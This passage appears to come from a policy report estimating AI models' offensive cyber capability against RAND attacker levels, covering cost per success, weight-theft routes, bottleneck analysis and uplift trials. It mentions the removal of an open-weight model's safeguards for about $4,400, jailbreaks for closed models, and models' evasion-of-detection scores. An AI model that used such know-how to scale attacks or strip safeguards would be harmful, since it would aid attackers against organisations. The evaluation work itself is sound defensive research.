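RAND limits each attack level by money as well as labor, and every test attempt by a model has a price. Evaluators can compare the two through the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, then:

expected cost per success = c / p

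Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, published in December 2025, argues for reporting the expected cost per success alongside success rates. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and each attempt costs $1, an attacker can expect to spend about $100 per success, which many attackers could afford despite the low success rate. Irregular therefore counts a rarely solved problem as practically solved if the expected cost is manageable. Only a problem that the model never solves marks a likely limit on its capability.

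The argument applies best to attackers who have many possible targets, can retry freely and need only an occasional success. Irregular excludes cases such as a state attacking one specific live system, where a failed attempt might alert the defenders or permanently close off the route.

### Retries and one-shot attacks

Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones was a 30% success rate. If each attempt succeeds at that rate, the expected cost of one success is 3.3 times the cost of an attempt. Five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). An attacker who wants a 95% chance has to budget for nine attempts, nearly three times the expected cost. An attacker who can try only once has a 30% chance, even with money left for more attempts.

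These figures hold only if attempts are independent. But as the table shows, a 30% average success rate can include targets that the model never beats.

| How the 30% average arises | Chance of at least one success in five tries at one target |
|---|---|
| The model beats every target 30% of the time | 83% |
| It beats half of the targets 60% of the time and the rest never | 49% |
| It always beats 30% of the targets and never beats the rest | 30% |

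An attacker who switches to a new random target after each failure needs 3.3 attempts on average in all three cases. But an attacker who wants one particular company's model weights may have picked a target that the attacker's model can't breach in any number of attempts.

Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model built on the progress a different model had made against the same system, which saved time and money.

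Defenders change the calculation too. If each failure has a probability d of alerting a defender who then shuts the attacker out, the chance of ever succeeding is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success (p), the attacker's chance of succeeding before a failure raises the alarm is 81% if one failure in ten raises it, 46% if half do, and 30% if all do. A successful attempt can also give the attacker away. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) used AI judges to rate how discreetly agents worked. None of the eight models tested solved the task discreetly in more than 54% of its runs.

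### What published tests cost

Only some evaluation reports include costs. Fortune (2026) describes tests that Irregular ran with Wiz, a cloud security company, and *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) collects prices from AISI and Anthropic. The table combines these with other published figures.

| Model | Task | Cost | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed leading model | Exploiting misused cryptography | $3.81 per attempt | 1.7% success, or $224 per success | Irregular, December 2025 |
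| Unnamed leading model | Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | $40.18 per attempt | 4.16% success, or $965 per success | Irregular, December 2025 |
| Several models | Advanced security challenges | Under $50 | Challenge completed | Fortune, January 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | Reverse engineering that took an expert about 12 hours | $1.73 | One success | Crosley, on an April 2026 test |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Cyber range, 100 million tokens | About $85 per attempt | Neither finished The Last Ones | AISI, July 2026 |
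| GLM-5.2 | Cyber range, 100 million tokens | About $46 per attempt | Did not finish The Last Ones | AISI, July 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber range, 100 million tokens | $1.19 per attempt | Did not finish The Last Ones | AISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Building a browser exploit from a published fix | $20.40 | One success, with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention | Crosley, on a September 2026 report |
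| Unnamed leading model | Finding a way to attack AISI's own research platform | Under £150 | One five-step attack found | AISI, July 2026 |

A single attempt at any of these tasks fits within OC1's $1,000. But the rows with one success don't give an expected cost, because other attempts might have failed. The browser exploit was built from a published fix, so it works only on browsers that haven't installed that fix. Valuing it at $500,000, RAND's example of what an analyst might estimate for buying or developing an attack on Chrome, would therefore overrate it.

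Fortune reports that the tasks would typically cost close to $100,000 if humans did them, but the figure probably covers more than the time spent on them. At $100 an hour, it would pay for 1,000 hours, far more than the tasks in most cyber tests take.

Even a measured expected cost can be very uncertain. A success rate of 4.16% matches one success in 24 attempts. If Irregular ran only 24 attempts, the 95% interval for the expected cost would run from about $190 to $38,000, or from well within OC1's budget to well above OC2's. The expected cost also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing attempt. Successful attempts at this task cost $7.15 on average. If all of them ended before reaching $10, an attacker who stopped every attempt at $10 would pay at most $240 per success instead of $965.

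A pricing mistake can change which budget level covers an attack, as estimates for The Last Ones show. The blogger Drew Breunig initially estimated that each Mythos Preview attempt cost $12,500. Crosley traces this figure to a calculation that priced all 100 million tokens as output. Most tokens in a long run are usually input, which costs less. Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus 4.6, so scaling up the $85 cost of an Opus 4.6 attempt gives about $425. At 3 successes in 10 attempts, the expected cost per success is about $1,400, slightly above OC1's ceiling. The $12,500 estimate would have given about $42,000, which only an OC3 budget covers.

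Because the sample is small, the $1,400 estimate has a range of $650 to $6,400. An amateur with $1,000 could buy two attempts and would have about an even chance of one success, if the network had no defenders and someone supplied the foothold.

Failed attempts also need to be converted into costs. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, which would have cost about $850 in total. But a model with a true success rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time, and its expected cost per success would be only about $330. The failures alone therefore don't show that success was beyond an amateur's budget. How far the attempts got is better evidence. In AISI's comparison of seven models up to Opus 4.6, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. Irregular recommends reporting how much an evaluator spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after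 $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2.

### The OC budgets per hour of work

Dividing each budget ceiling by the labor-hours estimated earlier gives the money available per hour of work. The last column shows how many range attempts the whole budget would buy at $85 each.

| Level | Budget ceiling | Labor-hours | Budget per hour | Attempts at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 24 to 40 | $25 to $42 | 11 |
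| OC2 | $10,000 | 120 to 200 | $50 to $83 | 117 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 4,800 to 9,600 | $104 to $208 | About 11,800 |
| OC4 | $10 million | About 190,000 | About $53 | About 118,000 |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 3.8 million or more | $263 or less | About 11.8 million |

RAND's definitions give a "total budget" for "the specific operation" but don't mention wages. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) cites average pay of $125,034 a year for a US penetration tester, or about $66 an hour, which can be compared with the hourly figures. At that rate, wages would use up roughly all of an OC2 budget and a third to two-thirds of an OC3 budget, and at about $12.5 million they would exceed the whole OC4 budget. An OC4 agency must therefore either pay much less than US market rates or pay its staff from a separate budget. The second explanation seems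 more likely because a state institution has permanent staff. A hobbyist's budget also excludes wages, since hobbyists work unpaid.

AI's effect on the budget depends on whether the budget includes wages. If it does, a model that replaces $50,000 of labor for $500 frees $49,500 for other expenses. If it doesn't, the same model adds $500 to the budgeted costs, because the tokens are a new expense and the labor was never in the budget. It is safer to compare token costs with the budget ceiling, and the labor saved with the team size and duration, because subtracting the dollar value of that labor from RAND's budget could remove wages that the budget never included.

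An attack's cost is therefore better evidence for ruling out an attacker level than for establishing one. An OC2 attacker can't afford an attack that costs $40,000 in tokens. An amateur can afford one that costs $400 but may still lack the skill to set it up.

### The other costs of an operation

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that a model can change the economics of attacks without carrying out an attack on its own. Many defenders rely on what Irregular calls attacker scarcity. Skilled attackers are few, so they choose their targets carefully. A software company with 50 employees may be safe from expert attackers only because they have better targets. If models make the hardest steps cheap, such companies become worth attacking, and larger ones face more attempts than their security staff can review.

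The essay's example is Spell Bound, a cryptography task in which the model must find a flaw in an unusual signature scheme and forge signatures. Irregular says that tasks like this recently marked the boundary between leading models and real experts. The essay gives no prices or success rates, so it supports a claim about cost and volume in principle but doesn't show how much any operation now costs.

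That depends on everything the attacker pays for besides tokens. If every failure uses up a target, the cost of an operation that continues until its first success is:

total = F + (a + s + r) / p

Here *F* is the one-time cost of infrastructure, setup and access to the model. Each attempt costs *a* for tokens, *s* for supervision and *r* for preparing a fresh target.

Suppose each attempt costs $10 in tokens, $22 in supervision (20 minutes at $66 an hour) and $200 in target preparation. With a 30% success rate and $2,000 in one-time costs, the expected cost of one success is about $2,770, of which tokens account for $33. Doubling the success rate would save about $390, far more than making tokens free. An amateur could easily afford the tokens but not the whole operation. Someone who ran it a hundred times could spread the $2,000 across all the runs, which is one reason the number of attacks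 may increase before the attacks themselves change.

The numbers in this example are invented, but supervision is a real expense. When AISI tested its own research platform, the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. Separating the important findings in the source code from the noise took the most human time and required AISI's most experienced engineers, whom an amateur doesn't have. In the GLM-5.3-Flash example, 20 minutes of supervision at $66 an hour would cost slightly more than the model did.

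Finding a target also adds to an attacker's costs. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, models solved 9 of 10 challenges, but costs rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 when agents had to search a broad area instead of attacking a specified target.

Access to the model can be free or expensive. According to Crosley, a team with no previous experience spent about $4,400 on computing to remove the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. That is over four times OC1's budget, although an experienced team might have needed only $1,200. But within days of the release, other developers had published versions without safeguards, so later users didn't have to pay for the removal. For a closed model, an attacker might need stolen access or a reliable jailbreak, which the token price doesn't include.

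### Falling prices and growing token budgets

Token prices have fallen quickly. Mythos 5 costs 60% less per token than Mythos Preview did. If Mythos 5 used as many tokens as Mythos Preview on The Last Ones and succeeded as often, the expected cost would drop from about $1,400 to $570. That would move it from OC2's budget into OC1's without any improvement in the model's skill.

Open-weight models can cost even less. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for the open-weight GLM-5.2. In a separate comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These comparisons exclude harder tasks that one of the models failed. On those tasks, the cheaper model may need many more attempts or never succeed.

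A new model doesn't always lower the cost of success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GPT-5.5 solved more attack scenarios than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. But Irregular found that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about the same as GPT-5.5 or slightly more. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on real products were substantially cheaper than Sol's, assuming equal token prices.

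Larger token budgets raise the cost of an attempt. If the price per token falls by 60% but an attacker uses ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs four times as much. The extra spending may still be worthwhile, because some tasks are impossible on a small budget. AISI found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved range results by up to 59%, and that using the extra tokens required no particular technical skill, so even an amateur can gain some performance by spending more.

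AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first falls as the token budget grows, then rises because failing runs keep using tokens after a fatal mistake. The lowest cost per success is the best estimate of what a careful attacker would pay.

Average scores across many tasks can hide whether repeated short attempts would solve a particular task. In AISI's example, a model scores 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If every attempt uses its full budget, the expected number of tokens per success is 40 million for short attempts and about 167 million for long ones. Twenty-five short attempts use the same 50 million tokens as one long attempt, and would succeed at least once 72% of the time if each had an independent 5% chance of success. But the 5% may instead come from a few easy tasks that the model always solves, in which case short attempts would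 never solve the others.

Dollar figures therefore go out of date quickly, and Irregular suggests repeating tests or reporting token counts alongside costs. Evaluators can also fix the spending and measure the success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares models on Cybench at set cost levels. The limits could be $1,000 for OC1 and $10,000 for OC2, minus the attacker's other expenses. This is less useful at OC3, where $1 million would buy thousands of attempts and few attackers could make that many against one defended target.

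## Checking every part of an operation, not only technical skill

Labor and token costs are the easiest parts of an attack to estimate from test results, but an attacker who can cover both can still fail. Suppose a criminal has $1 million and a model that does the work of ten hackers, and wants data from a network with no outside connection. However good the model is at hacking, the criminal probably still needs an employee who will carry the data out, or someone who can get into the building.

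An attacker capability level therefore has several components, and a surplus of one often can't make up for a lack of another. The table splits RAND's definitions into eight components, and its other two columns give rough judgments about models in late 2026.

| Component | What a model can supply | What the attacker still has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Technical labor | Much of it, for tasks within its time horizon | Supervision, and work too long for the model |
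| Rare expertise | Some, such as finding unknown flaws | Knowledge that isn't public, such as how one company's systems work |
| Money | Savings on labor | Funds for everything else |
| Infrastructure | Help with setting up servers and tools | Accounts and equipment that don't attract attention |
| Human sources | Convincing messages | People willing to betray their employer |
| Physical access | Help with planning | Someone on site |
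| Legal cover | Nothing | Protection from a state |
| Patience | Agents that work around the clock | An organization that will fund months or years without results |

An operation needs only the components its plan depends on. An attacker who can get in through a software flaw doesn't have to bribe anyone, so a lack of human sources matters only if no other route is open. Judging whether one is open requires a list of the possible routes.

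### The routes to a model's weights

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that directly help an attacker reach and steal a model's weights. It included a vector if it found evidence of successful use, several experts testified to uses that aren't public, or most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work. The last column of the table is a rough judgment of how well current cyber tests cover each of the nine categories.

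| Category | Vectors | Examples | Coverage in cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting known flaws or zero-days | Covered |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Using exposed passwords, deceiving employees | Mostly covered, but few tests include deception |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Exploiting flaws in login or encryption systems | Touched, through cryptography and login tasks |
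| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the data | Touched, if a range contains such a mistake |
| AI-specific | 5 | Attacking machine-learning software | Largely ignored |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, reaching isolated networks | Ignored, apart from a few puzzles |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Break-ins, planted devices | Ignored |
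| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a vendor or its code | Touched, through tasks on flawed software packages |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate | Ignored |

The four categories that tests largely or wholly ignore contain 20 of the 38 vectors. That count doesn't measure the categories' importance, because attackers use some vectors constantly and others, such as a military takeover, hardly ever.

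The missing categories probably matter most for claims about OC4 and OC5. RAND's experts judged eight attack vectors likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. If a model makes a criminal group much better at hacking, the group doesn't automatically gain the ability to use any of those eight.

Attackers without state backing can also use some nontechnical routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who studied the theft of AI know-how, found that experts rated human-intelligence threats as highly feasible at all five OC levels. The routes open to amateurs work mainly because defenders make mistakes, such as leaving credentials exposed. Compromising the hardware supply chain is much harder for OC1 and OC2, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a sustained presence. Some physical tools are cheap, though. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can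 give an attacker full remote control of a device.

### What the feasibility scores measure

RAND's experts scored the feasibility of each vector at each OC level from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score roughly represents the likelihood that a single operation at that level could carry out the attack against an average technology company with widely available security. The attack has to bring the attacker closer to the weights but doesn't have to obtain them by itself.

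An attack counts as feasible only if the target has a weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. Cyber tests mostly measure whether the attacker can exploit the weakness. The evaluator usually guarantees that the weakness exists by choosing the target, and testing a model doesn't show whether a human attacker would risk prison. A 90% success rate in a test therefore doesn't translate directly into a feasibility score of 5.

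The scores are also uncertain. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. They agreed fairly well about digital attacks but much less about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They also agreed more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. The expert estimates are therefore weakest roughly where cyber tests provide the least evidence.

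Because OC3 includes both insiders and criminal groups, each OC3 score describes whichever of these attackers is best at that vector. One score might describe a hacking syndicate and another a disgruntled employee, so there may be no single attacker who matches all the OC3 scores.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also report scores from 1 to 5, but they asked experts for yes-or-no ratings and converted the combined answers to that scale. A 5 in their study may mean that nearly every expert considered an attack feasible, not that the attack would nearly always succeed.

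### What separates OC3 from OC4

An appendix to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's report on autonomous cyber agents matches a few techniques to capability levels and suggests tests for each. It assigns three techniques to OC3 and above: using exposed credentials, exploiting reported flaws that the vendor hasn't fully fixed, and gaining extra privileges after getting in. It reserves two for OC4 and above: finding and exploiting individual zero-days, and keeping access to a system over time.

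The zero-day boundary is less clear than this suggests. The institute also writes that attackers from OC3 upward are more likely than those at OC1 and OC2 to find and exploit zero-days. RAND advises defenders at SL3 to assume an attacker might have zero-days, and at SL4 it plans for attackers with access to large numbers of them. The number of zero-days an attacker has is probably a better dividing line than whether it has any.

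The most advanced technique in an operation doesn't determine the operation's level. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra found and used two zero-days, which the appendix lists as an OC4 technique. But this result doesn't show that Astra could maintain access to a defended network for months, and it has nothing to do with legal cover or human sources.

The appendix suggests cyber ranges and attack-and-defense contests as tests of persistent access. These can show whether a model knows how to keep access, but an attempt that lasts hours can't show whether the access would survive a year of software updates, staff changes and security reviews.

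### Google DeepMind's bottleneck framework

Bottleneck analysis of AI attacks goes back to Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025), which started from over 12,000 real cases in which someone tried to use AI in a cyberattack. Many of the uses were mundane, such as researching known flaws or making fraudulent emails more persuasive. The cases show what attackers wanted from AI, but not how much it helped them.

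Rodriguez and colleagues used these cases and other records of attacks to choose seven typical attack chains: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, zero-day attacks and two common attacks on websites. They divided each chain into phases, identified the phases attackers find hardest, and selected tests of the skills those phases need. The last step is to estimate how much easier a model makes each phase, using measures such as time saved, success rate, expertise required and how easily the attacker can repeat the work on other targets. They compare this approach to measuring inflation with a basket of goods.

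To find the bottlenecks, Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The experts assumed a Google security expert of median skill would do the work. The researchers priced that person's time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it used at least 10% of the attack's resources.

| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
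|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses the flaw to run code | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Establishes a lasting presence | 2 | 3% |
| Command and control | Communicates with the compromised machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or destroys data, for example | 5 | 18% |

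These shares limit how much a model can save by improving one phase. If weaponization became free, an attack with the average shares would still cost 64% of its original price. If reconnaissance became free as well, a $1 million operation would still cost about $450,000, far more than OC2's $10,000.

One unusual case can distort such averages. Where actions on objectives were a bottleneck, they cost $525,000 on average. The average falls to $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which spies got into many organizations through a software supplier. If the $525,000 average covers five attacks, this stage of the SolarWinds attack cost about $2.6 million.

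The 10% definition identifies phases that use a large share of the resources, but those phases don't necessarily stop anyone. A rich attacker can pay for weaponization, and an attacker can fail at a step that takes few resources if they have no way to do it. Because the estimates assume a competent professional, they also don't show which steps an amateur couldn't complete at any price. The number of bottlenecks also depends on how finely the analyst divides the attack. A phase that uses 16% of the resources would stop being a bottleneck if the analyst split it into two phases of 8% each.

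The model results are now mainly of historical interest. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 private challenges from Pattern Labs (now Irregular), with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It succeeded 40% of the time on operational security, which includes evading detection, but only about 6% of the time on exploiting vulnerabilities. On Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra did much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evasion. The tests are different, but evasion may now be the weaker skill. If so, an analyst still relying on the 2025 bottlenecks would focus on the wrong skill.

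### The arithmetic of a weak step

Success rates multiply across independent steps, so one weak step can hold down the whole operation. (Expert-built risk models use the same multiplication with estimated probabilities.) With one try at each step, four steps at 90% and one at 10% give:

0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 6.6%

Suppose a new model raises the four strong steps to 99%. Each of those steps now fails a tenth as often, which would look like great progress in a test of those skills. But the whole operation succeeds only slightly more often:

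0.99⁴ × 0.1 = 9.6%

Even perfect performance on the four strong steps couldn't raise the overall success rate above 10%. Improving the weak step from 10% to 20% while leaving the others at 90% gives an overall rate of 13%, and improving it to 90% gives 59%.

The same new model can therefore matter a great deal to one attacker and hardly at all to another. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra scored 1 and 10 out of 22 on OpenAI's targets, and 51% and 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks. The table uses each pair of scores as success rates for the weak step in an operation whose four other steps each succeed 90% of the time. Test scores aren't real step probabilities, so the table only illustrates the size of the difference.

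| Weak step | Whole operation with GPT-5.6 Sol | Whole operation with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting an unknown flaw | 3% | 30% |
| Evading detection | 33% | 34% |

Retries can also remove a bottleneck. If the attacker in the original example can safely try the 10% step ten times, with independent attempts, the chance of completing that step rises to 65% and the chance of completing the whole operation rises to 43%. A second route around the step has a similar effect. An analyst should therefore check whether the attacker has only one way to complete a step, and only one chance, before calling it a bottleneck.

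### What an average can hide

An average lets a strong component make up for a weak one, even when the attack needs both. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from the consulting firm Booz Allen, ranks 18 models by its Cyber Weapon Index, which averages a score for finding vulnerabilities in compiled software and a score for progress through an attack on a company network. The index is a useful example because the firm also published the component scores. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the firm launched the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks.

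| Model | Vulnerability research | Attack execution | Index | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control of the network |
| Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control of the network |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining credentials |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 34 | 23 | Moving between machines |
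| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 34 | 17 | Initial access |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 have the same index score but different strengths. An attacker who already has a stolen password would probably prefer Muse Spark, while one who needs a new software flaw might prefer Kimi K3. Using the lower of each model's two scores instead of their average would give Muse Spark only 20, which is too low if the attacker doesn't need a new flaw. The right way to combine the scores depends on the planned operation.

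Each component score also combines different results. Opus 4.8 has a higher execution score than GLM-5.2 but didn't get as far, probably because the score rewards reliable progress while the last column records the furthest point reached. The vulnerability score combines a planted flaw in a small program with a real flaw in a large one. Booz Allen says that models of all kinds scored near the maximum on the planted flaw, although eight of the 18 models have a vulnerability score of zero. It also says that nine leading models scored zero on the real flaw, but later says that Anthropic's best models identified it. The Next Web notes that the report doesn't reconcile the two statements about the real flaw.

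An October update from Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people can run on their own computers, ranked seventh but scored 70 for attack execution, compared with 86 for the best US model. Its rank understates how useful it might be to an attacker who already has access to a system. The update also reports that Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 refused the attack requests. These models may still have the skill to carry out the attacks, even though the tester couldn't access it.

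The index also tests models without supporting software, which a real attacker could add. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked 15th with a score of 13, while Claude Mythos led with 80. But Booz Allen reports that Claude Sonnet rivaled Mythos once the firm gave it software that connected it to tools and kept it on task. Anthropic finds that the techniques attackers request currently distinguish the most dangerous attackers, but it expects the software they build around the model to become the better indicator. An attacker may therefore be able to fix a weakness in the bare model easily.

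## Comparing AI with people, and people with and without AI

Researchers use human participants to test level claims in two ways. A head-to-head comparison tests a replacement claim by having AI agents and skilled people do the same work separately. An uplift trial tests an uplift claim by comparing people who have AI with people who don't. Researchers assign AI access at random because people who choose to use AI may already be better hackers than those who don't.

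### RAND's trial with lower-skilled attackers

AISI commissioned RAND to run an uplift trial on cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Some were novices and others were technical users, a few with a security background, but the trial excluded expert hackers. Half of the participants could use AI chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

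Participants had eight hours to work on three end-to-end attack chains, which involved network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and using software flaws. Each chain was a series of questions, so RAND could measure partial progress as well as completion and speed.

| Measure | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
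| Speed of those who finished a challenge, with AI compared to without | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | Almost nobody, with or without AI | Almost nobody, with or without AI |

The completion gains and speed differences were generally not statistically significant, so Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence of uplift as limited.

This is weaker than a finding that AI doesn't help. Suppose that half the participants were novices, split into groups of 39 with and without AI, and that about 30% of them finished the easiest chain. The 95% margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 20 percentage points, so a real gain of 18 points could easily fail a significance test. The margin on the difference between novices' and technical participants' gains would be about 29 points, and the observed difference was only 13, so the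 trial is too small to show that novices gain more.

Another problem is that the speed figures cover only people who finished. AI may have helped some weaker participants finish who otherwise would not have. These participants were probably slow, so the true gain in speed could be larger than 2.2 times.

AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift: AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than improving every later step. If that is right, 2025 chatbots were more likely to increase the number of OC1 attackers than to raise any of them to OC2.

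Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those participants, about a fifth of the AI group, needed three or more follow-ups. The result therefore applies to ordinary customers using models with working safeguards, whereas most published capability scores come from models with the safeguards off.

### How quickly the trial aged

RAND published the trial in May 2026 and, four weeks later, a retest of the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts that required no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a process hung. They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what almost nobody in the trial had managed.

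No novices took part in the retest, so RAND drew its conclusion about uplift from a test of the AI. The conclusion is still plausible, because so little was left for a novice to do. But the retest can't show why the results changed, because RAND switched from chatbots to an agent and to newer models at the same time.

The newest models in the trial came out in August 2025, nine months before the results. On AISI's trend of a doubling every 4.7 months, cyber time horizons grow nearly fourfold in nine months and more than tenfold by December 2026. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that by that December, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardened network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was urging organizations to revisit their risk assessments. The trial's null results provide very little evidence about models like these.

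In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 uplift trial practitioners about such problems. The solutions they document include standardized task libraries and evaluation setups with version numbers, which would make it easier to repeat a trial on each generation of models, with people as well as agents.

### Skill at using AI

An uplift trial measures what its participants get out of a model, which may be much less than the model can do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 people in a 24-hour university hacking contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't estimate uplift. But the researchers also ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges, using the same Claude models.

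The best agent scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, in about four hours of running time and for about $95. It was the best of 12 combinations of agent and model, and each had up to three attempts per challenge, so the comparison somewhat favors it. Even so, the models alone did better than most of the human teams, including teams that had help from the same models.

Much of the difference came from how people used the assistant. Participants with more AI experience succeeded at 62% of the tasks they brought to it, compared with 27% for the rest. Inexperienced users received 91% of the refusals. The weakest teams commonly pasted in the whole challenge again and again, hoping for a better answer.

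Experience with AI also seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Of the participants who knew little about security but had used AI a lot, 64% reached middling or high scores. Of those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved at most one challenge. This only weakly supports rating an attacker's skill with AI separately, as Zhang proposes, because Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had solved with AI, which partly measures hacking practice. The 64% may also represent just 7 of 11 people.

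*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern in biology, where models alone often outperformed the novices using them. A real attacker has longer to practice than a trial participant, so a trial with untrained users probably understates the uplift a persistent attacker would get. Adding a third group, in which the AI works alone, takes little extra work and shows how much of the AI's capability the users leave unused.

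### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a live network

The most realistic direct comparison took place on a large research university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* compared ten professionals with six existing AI agents and a new one, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model directs a team of agents. Each professional received $2,000 and a student-level account, and could actively work for up to ten hours over four days. The researchers scored each reported flaw for technical difficulty and severity.

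| Entrant | Rank | Valid findings | Score | Model cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | None |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 2 | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 of 8 | 90.0 | None |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Not reported |
| Lowest-ranked professional | 13 | 3 of 3 | 25.4 | None |
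| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Not reported |

The strong version of ARTEMIS ranks high with or without the study's scoring formula. It would also come second on severity alone, and third on difficulty alone or on the number of valid findings. But it cost about as much as a professional, whose rate the study puts at $60 an hour. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh.

GPT-5's performance varied widely with the agent program it ran in. It beat five of the ten professionals when run in ARTEMIS, two in Codex and none in CyAgent. Three other agents found nothing, two because they refused the task and one because it stalled. The claim that GPT-5 matches a median professional therefore applies only to GPT-5 running in ARTEMIS.

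ARTEMIS also made more mistakes than the professionals. In one case it reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. It struggled with graphical interfaces, and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found by using one. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers wouldn't load it. When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Its main difficulty was noticing the flaws, and newer models may well have less trouble with that.

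An OC3 team has ten professionals, but the ten in this study worked separately. Ten hours is only 5% to 8% of the labor in an OC2 operation. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The task was to report flaws. ARTEMIS tended to report them immediately, while the best professionals used one flaw to get further into the network. The study supports the claim that ARTEMIS can replace an OC2 attacker for about a day of technical work when there are no active defenders.

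### AI in hacking contests

Contests have many more human entrants, but they consist mostly of narrow tasks. Anthropic reports that Claude solved nothing in spring 2025 at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, two of the hardest contests. At an Airbnb contest that June, it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days.

Other AI entrants did better against broader fields. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes a 48-hour contest in 2025 between six AI teams and about 150 human teams, in which four of the AI teams solved nearly every challenge. One of them, CAI, solved 19 of 20. Its makers had spent about 500 hours building it, more than twice the labor in an OC2 operation, while another team spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. CAI is now open source, so a later attacker doesn't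 have to repeat the work of building it.

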